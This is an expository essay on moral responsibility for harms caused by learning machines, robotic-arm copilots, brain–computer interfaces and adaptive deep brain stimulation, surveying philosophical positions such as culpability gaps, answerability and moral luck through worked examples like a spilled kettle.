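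Da Silva also reports a stricter definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a responsibility gap exists only if a "merely minimal agent" did something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human would have been responsible had a human done it. With a robot arm, it can be hard to say who acted. If the system converted the man's command to move forward into a tilt, as Muelling and colleagues' pouring rule could, the spill was partly his doing, and it isn't clear what the human in the comparison is supposed to have done. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

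### Many hands

A harm can also lack an obvious culprit because many people contributed to it, as in the Therac-25 case. This "problem of many hands" is especially likely to arise for an arm with a copilot, because the arm's behaviour depends on the people who trained the decoder, those who wrote the arbitration rule and the clinician who calibrated the system for its user.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the case of the Herald of Free Enterprise to distinguish a responsibility gap from responsibility that is hard to assign. The ferry capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was finding out who was responsible for what and to what extent, whereas in a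 responsibility gap even a perfect investigation would find no one responsible.

Da Silva, however, follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in presenting the same ferry disaster as a possible responsibility gap. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive what might seem a fitting penalty. The two readings are compatible, because many people may each have been a little at fault, and their combined blame may still be less than seems fitting for 200 deaths.

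Another of Da Silva's cases involves a committee of three people and no machine. The committee will cut pay to fund safety measures if a majority agrees on each of three points. Suppose each member rejects a different point and therefore opposes the cut. Every point still passes by two votes to one, so the cut goes ahead. An employee who feels wronged by it will find that everyone on the committee was against it.

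According to *Uncovering the gap* (2025), the responsibility gap for AI always reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the problem of whether a group can be responsible as a group. The kettle case suggests that this is not quite right. If the clinician calibrated the decoder in a hurry, the manufacturer's warning about hot liquids was vague and the carer left the kettle within reach, that is a problem of many hands, and good records would help to sort it out. But if all of them did everything one could reasonably expect, and the arm tipped because of a combination of noise and clutter that no sensible test would have covered, better records would only confirm that nobody was at fault. Matthias's argument matters for cases like this.

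### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one gap among several. They call his the culpability gap. It opens when people who caused harm have a legitimate excuse because they could not reasonably have predicted or prevented it. The man can say he was steering towards the mug, and the developer can say the arm never tipped anything over in testing. Companies and bureaucracies created such gaps long before learning machines existed, but AI adds participants and makes the process harder to understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to be compensated.

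A gap in moral accountability arises when no one can explain why something was done. People constantly ask each other why they did things, often without blaming anyone, and being able to answer is part of ordinary social life. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for it. If the carer asks the man why he went for the kettle, he may not know whether he chose it. If a neural network picked the goal, the developer may not be able to explain it either.

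Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their decisions to a public forum, such as a parliament. When an agency relies on software, programmers and data analysts make many of the important choices. They often work for private contractors, and the public cannot easily question them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. If a public health service had supplied the robot arm, the carer could ask why officials considered it safe around hot drinks. The officials might have to admit that they had never seen how the company tested it.

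The fourth gap, in active responsibility, exists before anyone is hurt. Some people who build or use AI do not realise that preventing harm is their job. Others know it, but lack the training or the willpower to resist pressure. A team that measures success by blocks moved per minute might never think about the danger of boiling water. A clinician might know that she should watch the man make tea before she sends him home with the arm, but have no time to do it.

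Da Silva objects that these are different problems with different solutions, and that grouping them together invites confusion. An explanation of how the copilot works might satisfy the health service's critics and still leave the carer with nobody to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply in effect that each gap contributes to the others, and they propose to address them together by designing for meaningful human control. Both points hold in the kettle case. A log of what the copilot inferred would let the man explain himself, and it might show that somebody was careless, but if nobody was, the carer would still have nobody to blame.

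Their analysis corrects Matthias on an important point, because responsibility gaps can also arise with machines that do not learn. An arm that follows a fixed rule can still leave its user unable to explain what happened, and its engineers may have overlooked hot liquids.

### Answering without being at fault

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that when AI causes harm, there are usually too many responsible people rather than too few. By responsibility he means answerability. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything the duty required.

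Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, without having been negligent. It would still be callous of him to call the death unlucky and treat it as nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, in which he acknowledges his part, explains what happened and assures them that he took care. The answer can be short, but the parents are entitled to hear it from him even if they already know that he was not at fault.

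Kiener explains the source of this duty using the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something does not disappear when we fail to do it. If you had reason to take your children to the beach today and didn't, you now have reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver likewise had reason to avoid hitting anyone. Having failed, he should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents.

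Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, but admits that the argument is not conclusive. David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about how he weighed his reasons. One could also say that the driver owes the parents compassion, and perhaps an apology, without being responsible for anything.

Applied to AI, Kiener's condition covers many people. In one of his cases, a self-driving car skids in fog. Carol, an engineer, had designed its software to speed up on a clear road, but the software occasionally mistook a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, had bought fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. The crash would not have happened without both the software's mistake and the tyres' reduced grip. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because answerability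 does not come in degrees. The size of someone's contribution can affect how strong their duty to answer is and whom the victims should approach first.

If this is right, the man is just as answerable whether the machine's share of control was 0.3 or 0.7, because he contributed to the spill and had a duty to guard against hurting people with the arm. The developer, the manufacturer and the clinician meet the condition too. The carer may even have to answer for where the kettle stood, despite being the victim. Kiener does leave some people out, such as the designer of a faulty backup system that would have caused a crash if another fault hadn't caused it first.

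He admits that abundance is itself a problem, because making everybody answer is impractical and picking a few would be arbitrary. Part of his solution is that somebody can volunteer. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, an earlier paper of his, examines whether a person can take responsibility for harm that an AI causes simply by declaring that they do. If many people are already answerable, the declaration only has to make it fair for victims to turn to the volunteer. This weakens the natural objection that people can't become responsible just by saying they are, since the declaration doesn't have to create responsibility from nothing. A manufacturer could announce, for example, that it will answer for every injury its arm causes.

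None of this satisfies the demand for blame, but Kiener argues that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, we need blame only if their answers reveal that someone was at fault. A responsibility gap exists only when responsibility is absent and we need it, so where we don't need blame, its absence doesn't create a gap.

There are good reasons to accept this view. If everyone involved with the arm truthfully tells the carer that they took reasonable care, the carer may still feel that somebody should have made it safer. Either the carer is right, in which case somebody was at fault and there is no gap, or the carer is wrong and blame would fall on a person who does not deserve it. The view's weak point is incentives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worried that people take less care when they expect to be excused, and a duty to explain oneself may be a much weaker deterrent than the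 prospect of blame.

Matthias's conclusion therefore holds only in a narrower form. When everyone took reasonable care, nobody is to blame. Several people may still have to answer for the harm, and the law may require one of them to pay for it.

### Control over the risk

Some philosophers think even this concedes too much. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) reports Himmelreich's argument that a commander who cannot control what an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk of harm by deciding whether to deploy it. That may be all the control responsibility requires.

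*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* supports a similar view with an example. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but knew one was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive. Most people would hold the driver responsible. By the same reasoning, someone who uses an autonomous car or weapon knows, or ought to know, roughly what can go wrong, and accepts responsibility by using it anyway.

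The example shows that people can be responsible for events they could not control at the time, but it may not cover the cases that matter. The epileptic driver seems blameworthy because driving was an unreasonable risk to take. A surgeon who performs a necessary operation with a 1% risk of death also knowingly takes a risk, but we don't blame the surgeon when a patient dies despite good care. Matthias could accept all this, since he allows that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. The chapter also concedes that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

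It names the user as the most obvious culprit. This is plausible for a car or a weapon. The man with the robot arm also took a known risk, but his alternative may have been to ask someone else to lift every cup for him.

### Would a gap matter?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call people "deflationists" if they think the responsibility gap is nothing new or no real problem. They discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though every engineer took proper precautions. We accept this, and Simpson and Müller think we should accept the same from robots if the risk of failure is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that we know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people still dispute what it means for a learning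 machine. For example, nobody has settled how many kinds of container the developer of a kitchen robot arm should test.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that pessimists bear the burden of proving both that responsibility gaps arise and that we should be troubled by them. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that it makes no sense to ask whether we should be troubled, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that something is missing. This is a fair point about the word "gap", but Königs could drop the word and say that some harms have no culprit and that this is all right.

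Whether it is acceptable for no one to be responsible depends on what blame is for. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two purposes. If the purpose is prevention, a programmer who repairs the fault may prevent the next accident even if no one is punished. If it is to affirm that the victim matters, there are other ways to do so, such as a funeral for a dead soldier. The prevention argument assumes that someone will make the repair, and fear of blame is one reason companies do.

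Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that we have many ways of holding people responsible, and that when one does not fit, another often will. If we cannot blame the developer, we can still demand reasons. Da Silva answers that giving reasons is not the same as taking the blame, so filling one gap may leave another open. Tigard's reply would satisfy a carer who wants to understand what happened, but not one who wants someone punished.

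In 2016 John Danaher argued that robots would create a "retribution gap", because people have a strong tendency to look for someone to punish and robots will increasingly cause harm for which no one is a suitable target. One danger is that people will punish a scapegoat. According to Oimann and Tollon, Steven Kraaijeveld objects that our retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame and cannot justify it. His objection is a reason not to act on the desire to punish, but people who accept it may still feel that desire. In the kettle case, the man is the person the carer can see, so the carer could be strongly tempted to blame him whatever the copilot did.

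In a later article on tragic choices, Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Kiener lists the article among those that deny gaps are a problem. Sometimes every option wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the only available ventilator, and whoever decides has to live with the choice. Delegating the decision to a machine could relieve people of that burden. It might also hide a decision that people had already made, since somebody has to tell the machine which patients to prefer. And most accidents with a robot arm are not tragic in this sense, because the harm was avoidable, as in the tea example, where the man could have got his tea without anyone being scalded.

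### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon suggest that the debate has made so little progress because its participants disagree about what responsibility is. On one view, facts about a person's capacities, such as their knowledge and control, determine whether they are responsible, and we should hold them responsible only if they are. On the other view, which goes back to a 1962 paper by P. F. Strawson, our practices of holding people responsible are more basic, and to be responsible is to be a fitting target of reactions such as resentment and gratitude.

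Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors. Five start from the capacities a person needs to be responsible, such as control. Of these, Sparrow and Heather Roff find a responsibility gap, while Danaher, Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich doubt that there is one, although Danaher sees a gap in retribution. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from our practices of holding people responsible and find no gap. Oimann and Tollon did not find anyone who starts from practices and believes in the gap. This makes sense, because practices can change to fit new machines, whereas a person's lack of control stays the same however we react to it.

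Seven authors is a small sample, and the sorting is partly guesswork. It depends on whether an author uses words like "control" and "autonomy", which Oimann and Tollon acknowledge also appear in theories based on practices. Still, their diagnosis explains why Tigard's reply about how flexibly we respond to one another would not persuade Sparrow, who wants to know whether anyone has the capacities that would make a response fair.

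Both views face difficulties. If practices come first, it may seem that a majority could make small children responsible just by starting to blame them. The usual answer is that a reaction must also be fitting, but then we have to explain what makes it fitting, and control is an obvious candidate. If capacities come first, we have to say how much control is enough, which seems hard to do without consulting our reactions to cases like the epileptic driver. Oimann and Tollon mention Michael McKenna's theory as a possible compromise, since he treats being responsible and holding someone responsible as dependent on each other.

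The disagreement affects what counts as evidence about the robot arm. Suppose the carer at first resents the man, then learns that the copilot chose the kettle and becomes angry with the manufacturer instead. A philosopher who starts from capacities will ask what the man could have stopped and what the manufacturer could have foreseen, and will treat the carer's anger as a clue at best. A philosopher who starts from practices has to decide whether that anger is fitting, and it helps to know how other people would react in the carer's place.

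## Is the user of a brain–computer interface responsible for what the device does?

We rarely believe someone who punches another person and says they didn't mean to, because people have very good control over their own arms. *When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) asks whether a BCI user could make the same excuse more believably. In one case, Sam punches Alex in the head during a heated argument and immediately says he didn't intend it. We would still hold him responsible, unless his arm had jerked in a spasm or he had been stretching when Alex crept up beside him. In another, Bob has a robotic arm, which he moves by vividly imagining the movement he wants. His arm also punches Alex in the head during a heated argument, and he also says he didn't intend it.

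Bob might be telling the truth. He may have pictured the punch in anger without deciding to throw it, or the decoder may have misclassified other brain activity as a command. But the arm did what an angry man might well want, so Alex has reason to be suspicious.

### What Bob may have controlled and intended

Rainey and colleagues separate two kinds of control. Executive control is setting a goal, such as getting a cup. Implementational control is fitting the movement to the circumstances, such as opening the hand wider for a bigger cup. Sam has both. Bob sets his own goals, but the decoder does part of the implementing, and an arm that used sensors to correct its own grip would do more of it.

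They also distinguish three kinds of intention. A distal intention is a commitment to do something later, a proximal intention is an intention to start doing it now, and a motor intention guides the details of the movement. If Bob had resented Alex for weeks, he may have planned to hit him one day, or he may have decided on the spot. Sam's plan or violent daydream leads to nothing until he decides to act, whereas Bob's arm might respond to the daydream.

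Rainey and colleagues use the term "I" factor for whatever turns a plan into an action. Someone may want coffee for half an hour before getting up to make it, with no obvious event marking the point when they go from wanting to acting. Nobody knows what corresponds to the "I" factor in the brain, so engineers can't build a decoder to detect it. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this limits how much control a BCI can give, however skilled its user. This is plausible for devices that rely on imagined movements alone, but engineers can partly get around the problem by requiring a second signal, such as the eye tracking in Douglas and colleagues' simulated kitchen.

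### Poor control as an excuse and as a warning

Rainey and colleagues list four limits on BCI users' control. The device takes a long time to master, and the brain states that trigger it can occur involuntarily. Control is only ever partial, because the machine's processing helps determine the output. The results also aren't always predictable.

These limits seem to reduce Bob's blame, but he knows about them. If he knows his arm may lash out when he loses his temper, he may be reckless to use it near people who annoy him. Rainey and colleagues compare a trained driver with an untrained one. We can't fairly criticise someone who has never heard of gears for choosing the wrong gear, but we can blame them for driving at all. *BCI-Mediated Action, Blame, and Responsibility* (2020), a commentary on their article, points out that it is hard to say how control, foreseeability and responsibility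 are related even without a BCI.

Rainey and colleagues' answer depends on why the person is using the device. They compare two users of BCI-controlled wheelchairs: Nina, who has a serious disability and relies on hers daily, and Rick, who can walk and uses his for fun. If each accidentally drives into a bystander, Rainey and colleagues think Rick is more to blame, because he had no need to take the risk. For Nina, they borrow the idea of "reasonable adjustment" from British employment law, which requires employers to accommodate disabled workers. They think others should make allowances for her, as people in a hurrying crowd should for someone who can only walk slowly. Their proposal does not cover deliberate crimes committed with a BCI, which they would treat like other crimes.

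Nina is blameless if she saw the bystander but could not correct the chair in time, or if the BCI malfunctioned, but she is responsible if she failed to consider how likely she was to hit someone. Rainey and colleagues are less sure whether she is responsible if steering took so much of her attention that she never noticed the bystander.

The excuse and the warning conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. Nina lost control, but like the epileptic driver, she may still be to blame for setting out. Recklessness is knowingly taking a risk without a good enough reason. A need, such as getting to work, helps to justify a risk, but so does the risk being small or the person having no safer option. Rick, flying a BCI-controlled drone over an empty field, may therefore be less blameworthy than Nina, driving fast through a crowded station.

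The man in the kettle case can also plead necessity, but he may not have needed to reach past a freshly boiled kettle while his carer stood nearby. If he knew that the arm sometimes gripped the wrong object, he could have asked the carer to move the kettle first. A healthy volunteer who made the same reach just to try out the arm would be more to blame.

Rainey and colleagues suggest changing the software for a user who keeps misjudging the risk, so that the chair takes some evasive action automatically. That might prevent many accidents, but it also gives the machine more of the control. If the chair then swerves away from one person and into another, Nina can truthfully say that she didn't steer it there.

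### Acting without moving

Philosophers and lawyers have often defined actions as bodily movements that a person wills. On this definition, a user whose body is completely still while their robotic arm throws a punch has done nothing. Rainey and colleagues find that absurd, since a user could then run people over without having acted, and they want to widen the definition.

Theories of action can account for BCI use fairly easily. According to Donald Davidson's causal theory, an event is an action if the person's intentions, beliefs and desires caused it in the right way. Davidson thought of actions as bodily movements, but the theory works just as well for a robotic arm. Jennifer Hornsby holds that to act is to try to do something, whether or not the body moves. On either view, Bob acted if he meant to throw the punch.

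The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like this one. A gunman intends to shoot a sheriff, and his intention makes him so nervous that his finger cramps and fires the gun. His intention caused the shot, but it seems wrong to call the shot his action, because he had no control over the cramp. A BCI creates new ways for this to happen. Bob might intend to hit Alex tomorrow, and the decoder might turn that intention into a punch today.

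BCI actions also have an unusual structure. Philosophers call an action basic if the person doesn't do it by doing something else. Raising an arm is basic, while turning on a light is non-basic, because one does it by pressing a switch. Moving a robotic arm by imagining a movement is also non-basic. Rainey and colleagues think catching a ball with such an arm is more like catching it with a net than with a hand. The user has to concentrate on the device instead of watching the ball, and may silently repeat "right, right, right" to move it.

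Users may control some parts of a movement and not others. With an active BCI, the user can start a movement but can steer it only if the device keeps taking commands during the movement. If the device predicts what the user wants, the user may only be able to stop the movement. With a passive BCI, the user may not act at all. On the causal theory, the rider whose wheelchair stopped when it detected their unease did not stop it, because no intention caused it to stop.

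A movement that someone neither started nor steered, but could have stopped, seems closer to something they allowed than to something they did. People can be to blame for what they allow, as when someone leaves a bath running, but only if they had a fair chance to prevent it. In the kettle case, the man started the reach and partly steered it. If the copilot chose the kettle and handled the grip and the tilt, the man is to blame for those parts only if he could have stopped them.

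### When imagining a movement is enough

In March 2024 Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink brain implant, played chess on a livestream by moving a cursor with his thoughts. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, uses his case to ask what happens when the user of a brain–computer interface (BCI) merely considers doing something. A player without a BCI can picture her pawn on d3, then on d4, before she reaches out to move it. A player with a BCI has to imagine a move to make it, so if he pictures d4 while still deciding, the BCI might play d4.

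Mehta divides the player's imagining into two parts, contemplating the possible moves and imagining the one he has chosen. These activate overlapping brain areas involved in vision and in planning movement, and the BCI acts on whichever pattern crosses its threshold. Nobody has found a neural marker that separates an intention to act from vivid imagination. Even the readiness potential, a build-up of electrical activity that precedes a movement, looks the same when people only imagine moving. If the BCI acts on the contemplation, Mehta calls the result "voluntary" but "unintentional".

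One objection is that people may imagine a chosen move more vividly than one they are only considering. Mehta replies that the vividness of mental images varies greatly from person to person, and that people with aphantasia can't form them voluntarily at all. Engineers could also raise the threshold so that the BCI ignores weaker signals. According to Mehta, the right threshold differs between users, and learning to control one's brain activity well enough takes long and tiring training. A higher threshold therefore means more effort for users, but that effort might be well worth it near a boiling kettle, where an unintended movement could scald someone.

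The label "voluntary" is doubtful. Mehta defines voluntary actions as those in which the person determines whether, when and how to act, but a player who was still choosing had not determined whether to move. The label also makes him sound more responsible than he is. It would be clearer to say that he was thinking voluntarily and the pawn moved against his will.

The problem may also be rarer than the chess example suggests. Arbaugh said he imagined the cursor moving, which is different from picturing a pawn on d4. But some implants decode a person's goal rather than a direction of movement, and the worry is more serious for these.

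A copilot can make a stray thought less dangerous or more dangerous. Suppose the man happens to think of tea, and this moves the hand 5 cm straight towards the kettle. The kettle and the mug were both 40 cm away, and now the kettle is 35 cm away and the mug 38 cm. If he wants the mug, he has made a detour of 3 cm. Under the rule for guessing goals described earlier, with equal priors, the probability that he wants the kettle is only 57%, and a cautious copilot would wait. If the engineers had given the kettle a prior of 75% because he often makes tea, the probability would now be 80%, and the copilot might reach for it. His thought would have raised the probability by only 5 percentage points, so the copilot would be acting mostly on the prior the engineers chose.

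### Moral luck

In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller starts with Saul and Paul, who each involuntarily imagine throwing a glass of water in a colleague's face during a dull faculty meeting. Nothing happens to Saul's colleague, but Paul has prosthetic arms controlled by a BCI. The BCI interprets his daydream as a command, and the arms throw the water. Miller thinks Paul is blameless because he did not choose to imagine it.

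Terry and Barry are harder to judge. Each is standing on top of a skyscraper with a business rival, Gary, and forms a plan to push him off at some later date. Terry has a crisis of conscience and drops the plan moments later. Barry would have done the same, but his BCI mistakes his distal intention (to act later) for a proximal one (to act now), and his prosthetic arms push Gary to his death. Barry had learned that BCIs can make this mistake, though he was not thinking of it at the time.

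Philosophers speak of moral luck when the blame someone deserves depends partly on things beyond their control. In the usual example, two drivers swerve onto the pavement equally recklessly, but only one hits a pedestrian. Philosophers disagree about whether that driver deserves more blame. Miller worries that a BCI exposes its users to an extra source of bad luck. Barry seems more blameworthy than Terry because a man is dead, but they differ only in what Barry's device did.

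Barry also seems to deserve punishment. Miller compares him with Jerry, whose car sometimes veers to the right. Jerry can't afford to repair it and has no other way to get to work. One evening it veers and kills a pedestrian. Miller finds it plausible that Jerry deserves punishment for involuntary manslaughter, because he should have been aware of the risk. Barry, too, should apparently have been aware of the risk in his case.

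Miller's earlier commentary, *BCI-Mediated Behavior, Moral Luck, and Punishment*, left this problem open. In the later article, he argues that Barry may deserve blame for the plan, but deserves neither blame nor punishment for Gary's death. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if we could reasonably have expected them to foresee it. Barry could have foreseen the death, but to do so reliably he would have had to check every passing intention in case his BCI acted on it. Using a BCI is already tiring. In focus groups, people with ALS doubted that they could use a BCI speller for more than an hour or so at a time, and one said that the noise of an ice maker could break their concentration.

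Miller argues that it would not be enough for users to monitor only their violent intentions, because other intentions can also do harm. In his example, Carrie is filling in a fraudulent tax return when a text message arrives. She decides to submit the return after answering, but her BCI submits it immediately, before her guilt can come back and stop her. Users would have to monitor so many kinds of plans that the demand would be unreasonable.

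This argument is convincing for Carrie but much less so for Barry, who did not need to monitor all his thoughts to avoid planning a murder while standing beside the victim on a roof. In a note, Miller mentions a compromise that would hold users responsible for a narrow set of murderous or violent intentions and excuse them for the rest. That seems better than excusing Barry completely.

Miller thinks it would be wrong for Barry to treat the death lightly, even if he is not to blame for it. Barry should feel what Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the particular pain of being the person through whom something terrible happened. Gary's family might also reasonably refuse to be in the same room as Barry. Miller is less sure that Barry should apologise, because an apology might imply that he was at fault.

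A copilot could act too early on an innocent plan. Suppose the man intends to make tea once his carer has left the room, and the copilot reaches for the kettle straight away. Miller's defence applies easily to him, since he planned nothing wrong and could hardly have been expected not to think about tea. The engineers have less of an excuse, because they built the copilot to act before the user has spelled out every step and so should have expected it to act too soon.

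### Decoders that nobody can read

Another argument for excusing users is that they usually can't tell how the decoder produced its output. Wolkenstein and colleagues note that an algorithm can be opaque because a company keeps it secret, because most people lack the training to understand it, or because it is too complex even for experts. If Bob can't understand why his arm moved, perhaps he could not have foreseen the punch and should not be blamed for it.

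People can predict many things that they don't understand. Rainey and colleagues remark that a highly skilled driver may know nothing about how an engine works. The driver still knows what the car will do when they turn the wheel, and the user of a BCI-controlled arm can also learn from experience how often it misreads their intentions. Not understanding how a device works excuses users only if it leaves them unable to predict the device's behaviour well enough to use it safely.

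Wolkenstein and colleagues also think opacity may matter less in a BCI than in a bank's credit-rating algorithm. A BCI works with a narrow set of data and chooses among relatively few outputs. Its user is also usually the one harmed by its mistakes, whereas a bank's algorithm makes decisions about other people. The researchers admit that this last difference does not hold when a BCI-controlled wheelchair hits a bystander.

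A copilot combines brain data with camera images and perhaps guesses about the user's habits. This makes its behaviour harder to predict, and its mistakes can scald a carer. But a copilot that chooses goals need not be opaque. The simplest version of the UCLA arm's gripping rule depended only on distance, and a user who knows this can keep the hand away from a kettle. If the hand strays there because the decoder misread him, he still has an excuse, but it doesn't depend on the copilot being opaque.

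Wolkenstein and colleagues suggest that the software could explain its decisions afterwards, though they worry that regular explanations would make users trust it too much. They also argue that BCI users need a veto because the device is part of their action and they may have no other way to perform it, whereas a bank can decide on a loan without an algorithm. A veto is difficult to build into a robotic arm. Rainey and colleagues consider describing each movement to the user for approval, but this would add to an already tiring task and make quick reactions impossible.

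### The BCI as a complicated tool

Some philosophers think BCIs raise no special problem of responsibility. Grübler (2011), in *Beyond the responsibility gap*, argues that even in simple cases we hold people responsible without requiring them to control every detail. An archer, for example, doesn't control the wind. He explains the appeal of the gap argument by distinguishing a descriptive third-person perspective from an interpretative first-person one. An engineer might describe Bob's punch as a series of signals and calculations in which nobody seems to be in charge. If Bob meant to do it, he could say that he hit Alex.

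Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that when we judge culpability, we should treat a BCI like any other tool, although a complex one. Many people would naturally assume that we can't tell whether a user is culpable until we know whether the BCI decoded their intention correctly, but Rathkopf thinks this requirement is confused.

Examples that support Rathkopf are easy to find. Suppose Bob tries to swat a wasp and the BCI decodes his intention correctly, but the arm hits Alex, who has just stepped in front of him. Bob is blameless. Now suppose Nina knows that her chair misreads her when she is tired, but she drives it along a crowded railway platform after a sleepless night. If it misreads her and she knocks someone over, she is to blame despite the decoding error. To judge them, we need to know what they intended, what they knew and how much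 care they took.

Whether the decoding was correct can still be useful evidence. A log showing that the decoder misclassified a thought about lunch as a punch would support Bob's story, and it might also help to show whether he committed an assault or was careless. Rathkopf could accept both points, because they concern how we find out what Bob intended, not what makes him culpable.

The tool view also fits much of what Rainey and colleagues say, since they think we should mostly treat BCI actions like other actions, perhaps as complicated tool use. Their allowance for necessary use applies to ordinary tools as well, though Miller's example suggests it has limits. Jerry needs his faulty car as badly as many people need a wheelchair, but Miller still thinks he deserves punishment.

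It is hard to see why blame should depend on whether a command travels through a muscle or an electrode, though a critic might say that BCIs differ from all earlier tools because no part of the body has to move. A more important difference is that thinking about an action can be enough to make a BCI carry it out, whereas a hammer doesn't move when someone only thinks about swinging it. BCI users may therefore find it harder to hold back, and we should take this into account when we judge what they could control.

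### When the tool chooses the goal

The tool view works less well when a copilot chooses the goal, because the user then also loses some executive control. Practical Ethics' *Mind the accountability gap* (2016) warned that an accountability gap may arise when people hand over decisions to intelligent medical devices. Greenbaum, a lawyer who writes about brain–machine interfaces, raises a similar concern about predictive AI software that may take over control. Grübler's point about details doesn't fully answer this worry, since the choice between a mug and a kettle is more than a detail.

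In a hypothetical case from an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post, someone sends a brain-controlled robot out to buy food for the evening but doesn't control it well enough, and it mows down 40 people at the deli counter. The owner did not intend to hurt anyone, but he chose the goal and should have thought about how the robot would pursue it, so we can blame him for a careless instruction. If the man in the kettle case wanted the mug and steered towards it, he gave no instruction about the kettle. He might still be to blame for using the arm near boiling water or for not stopping it when he could.

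Rainey and colleagues suggest that using a smart device may be like giving tasks to an employee. But a copilot, unlike an employee, can't be blamed for scalding someone. Wolkenstein and colleagues compare the BCI user to the owner of a domestic animal, who doesn't always know what the animal will do but is responsible for the results. This comparison is closer, because the owner's responsibility depends on what they know about the animal and how they handle it. But many owners train their own animals, whereas the manufacturer trained the copilot and should therefore share the responsibility. An owner can also get to know a dog over many years, while a manufacturer could change how a copilot behaves overnight with a software update, and what the man had learned about his arm might then mislead him.

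## Who is responsible when a device changes the brain it reads?

When a robot arm does harm, we can compare what it did with what its user intended. With a brain stimulator, this comparison may not show who is responsible, because the current can change what the person wants. If stimulation makes a cautious woman reckless and she drives too fast, she is still driving as she intends. The adaptive stimulators now on sale for Parkinson's disease aim to improve movement, but researchers are testing others that aim to change how people feel.

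### From brain signal to current

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends pulses of current through electrodes implanted in the brain. Conventional DBS keeps the current constant, while adaptive DBS adjusts it to the patient's brain activity. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The implant records the combined electrical activity of nearby neurons and calculates its strength in the beta band (13 to 30 cycles per second). Strong beta activity tends to accompany slow, stiff movement, and it weakens when drugs or stimulation relieve the symptoms. The device compares the beta signal with a threshold and raises or lowers the current accordingly.

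With a single threshold, the device responds to short bursts in less than a second. According to *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?*, it estimates the signal every 100 milliseconds, usually waits until the signal has stayed above the threshold for 200 to 500 milliseconds, and then takes about 250 milliseconds to change the current. With two thresholds, the device adjusts the current over minutes to keep the signal between them.

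People choose these thresholds. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, set up a commercial two-threshold system for eight patients. They initially placed the thresholds so that a patient's beta signal was above the upper one for a quarter of the day and below the lower one for another quarter. They also set a minimum and a maximum current, on average only 0.58 milliamps apart. The device could vary the strength of the pulses within that range, but not their frequency or duration.

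The device can still misread the brain. One patient's walking caused interference that looked like strong beta activity, so the device raised the current. Busch and colleagues warn that involuntary movements can have the same effect, and that the extra current may then make those movements worse. At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at its minimum or maximum in six of the 16 hemispheres, and the clinicians had to change the thresholds.

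These errors come from rules people wrote and settings people can inspect, so Matthias's argument about learning machines hardly applies to them. It would apply better to a stimulator that tuned itself. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* describes a step toward such a device. Its algorithm is meant to predict changes in beta activity and was studied with recordings from four patients.

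### What doctors use now

The manufacturer Medtronic (2025) announced approval of its adaptive system in the European Union and the United Kingdom in January 2025, and in the United States a month later. *Neurotech has a timing problem*, in the newsletter BCI, Decoded (2026), points out that the US approval covers the system's labelled use in Parkinson's disease and does not show that experimental controllers built on related hardware work.

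In the main trial, ADAPT-PD, patients who already had continuous stimulation tried adaptive stimulation at home. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, the two-threshold version gave them about 1.4 more hours a day of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements. But the results varied widely, with 22 patients doing better and 13 worse. Patients also knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation. They were almost as likely to choose an adaptive setting that had given them fewer good hours as one that had given them more. The researchers suggest that patients who chose settings with fewer good hours may have valued steadier symptoms or a stronger feeling of control.

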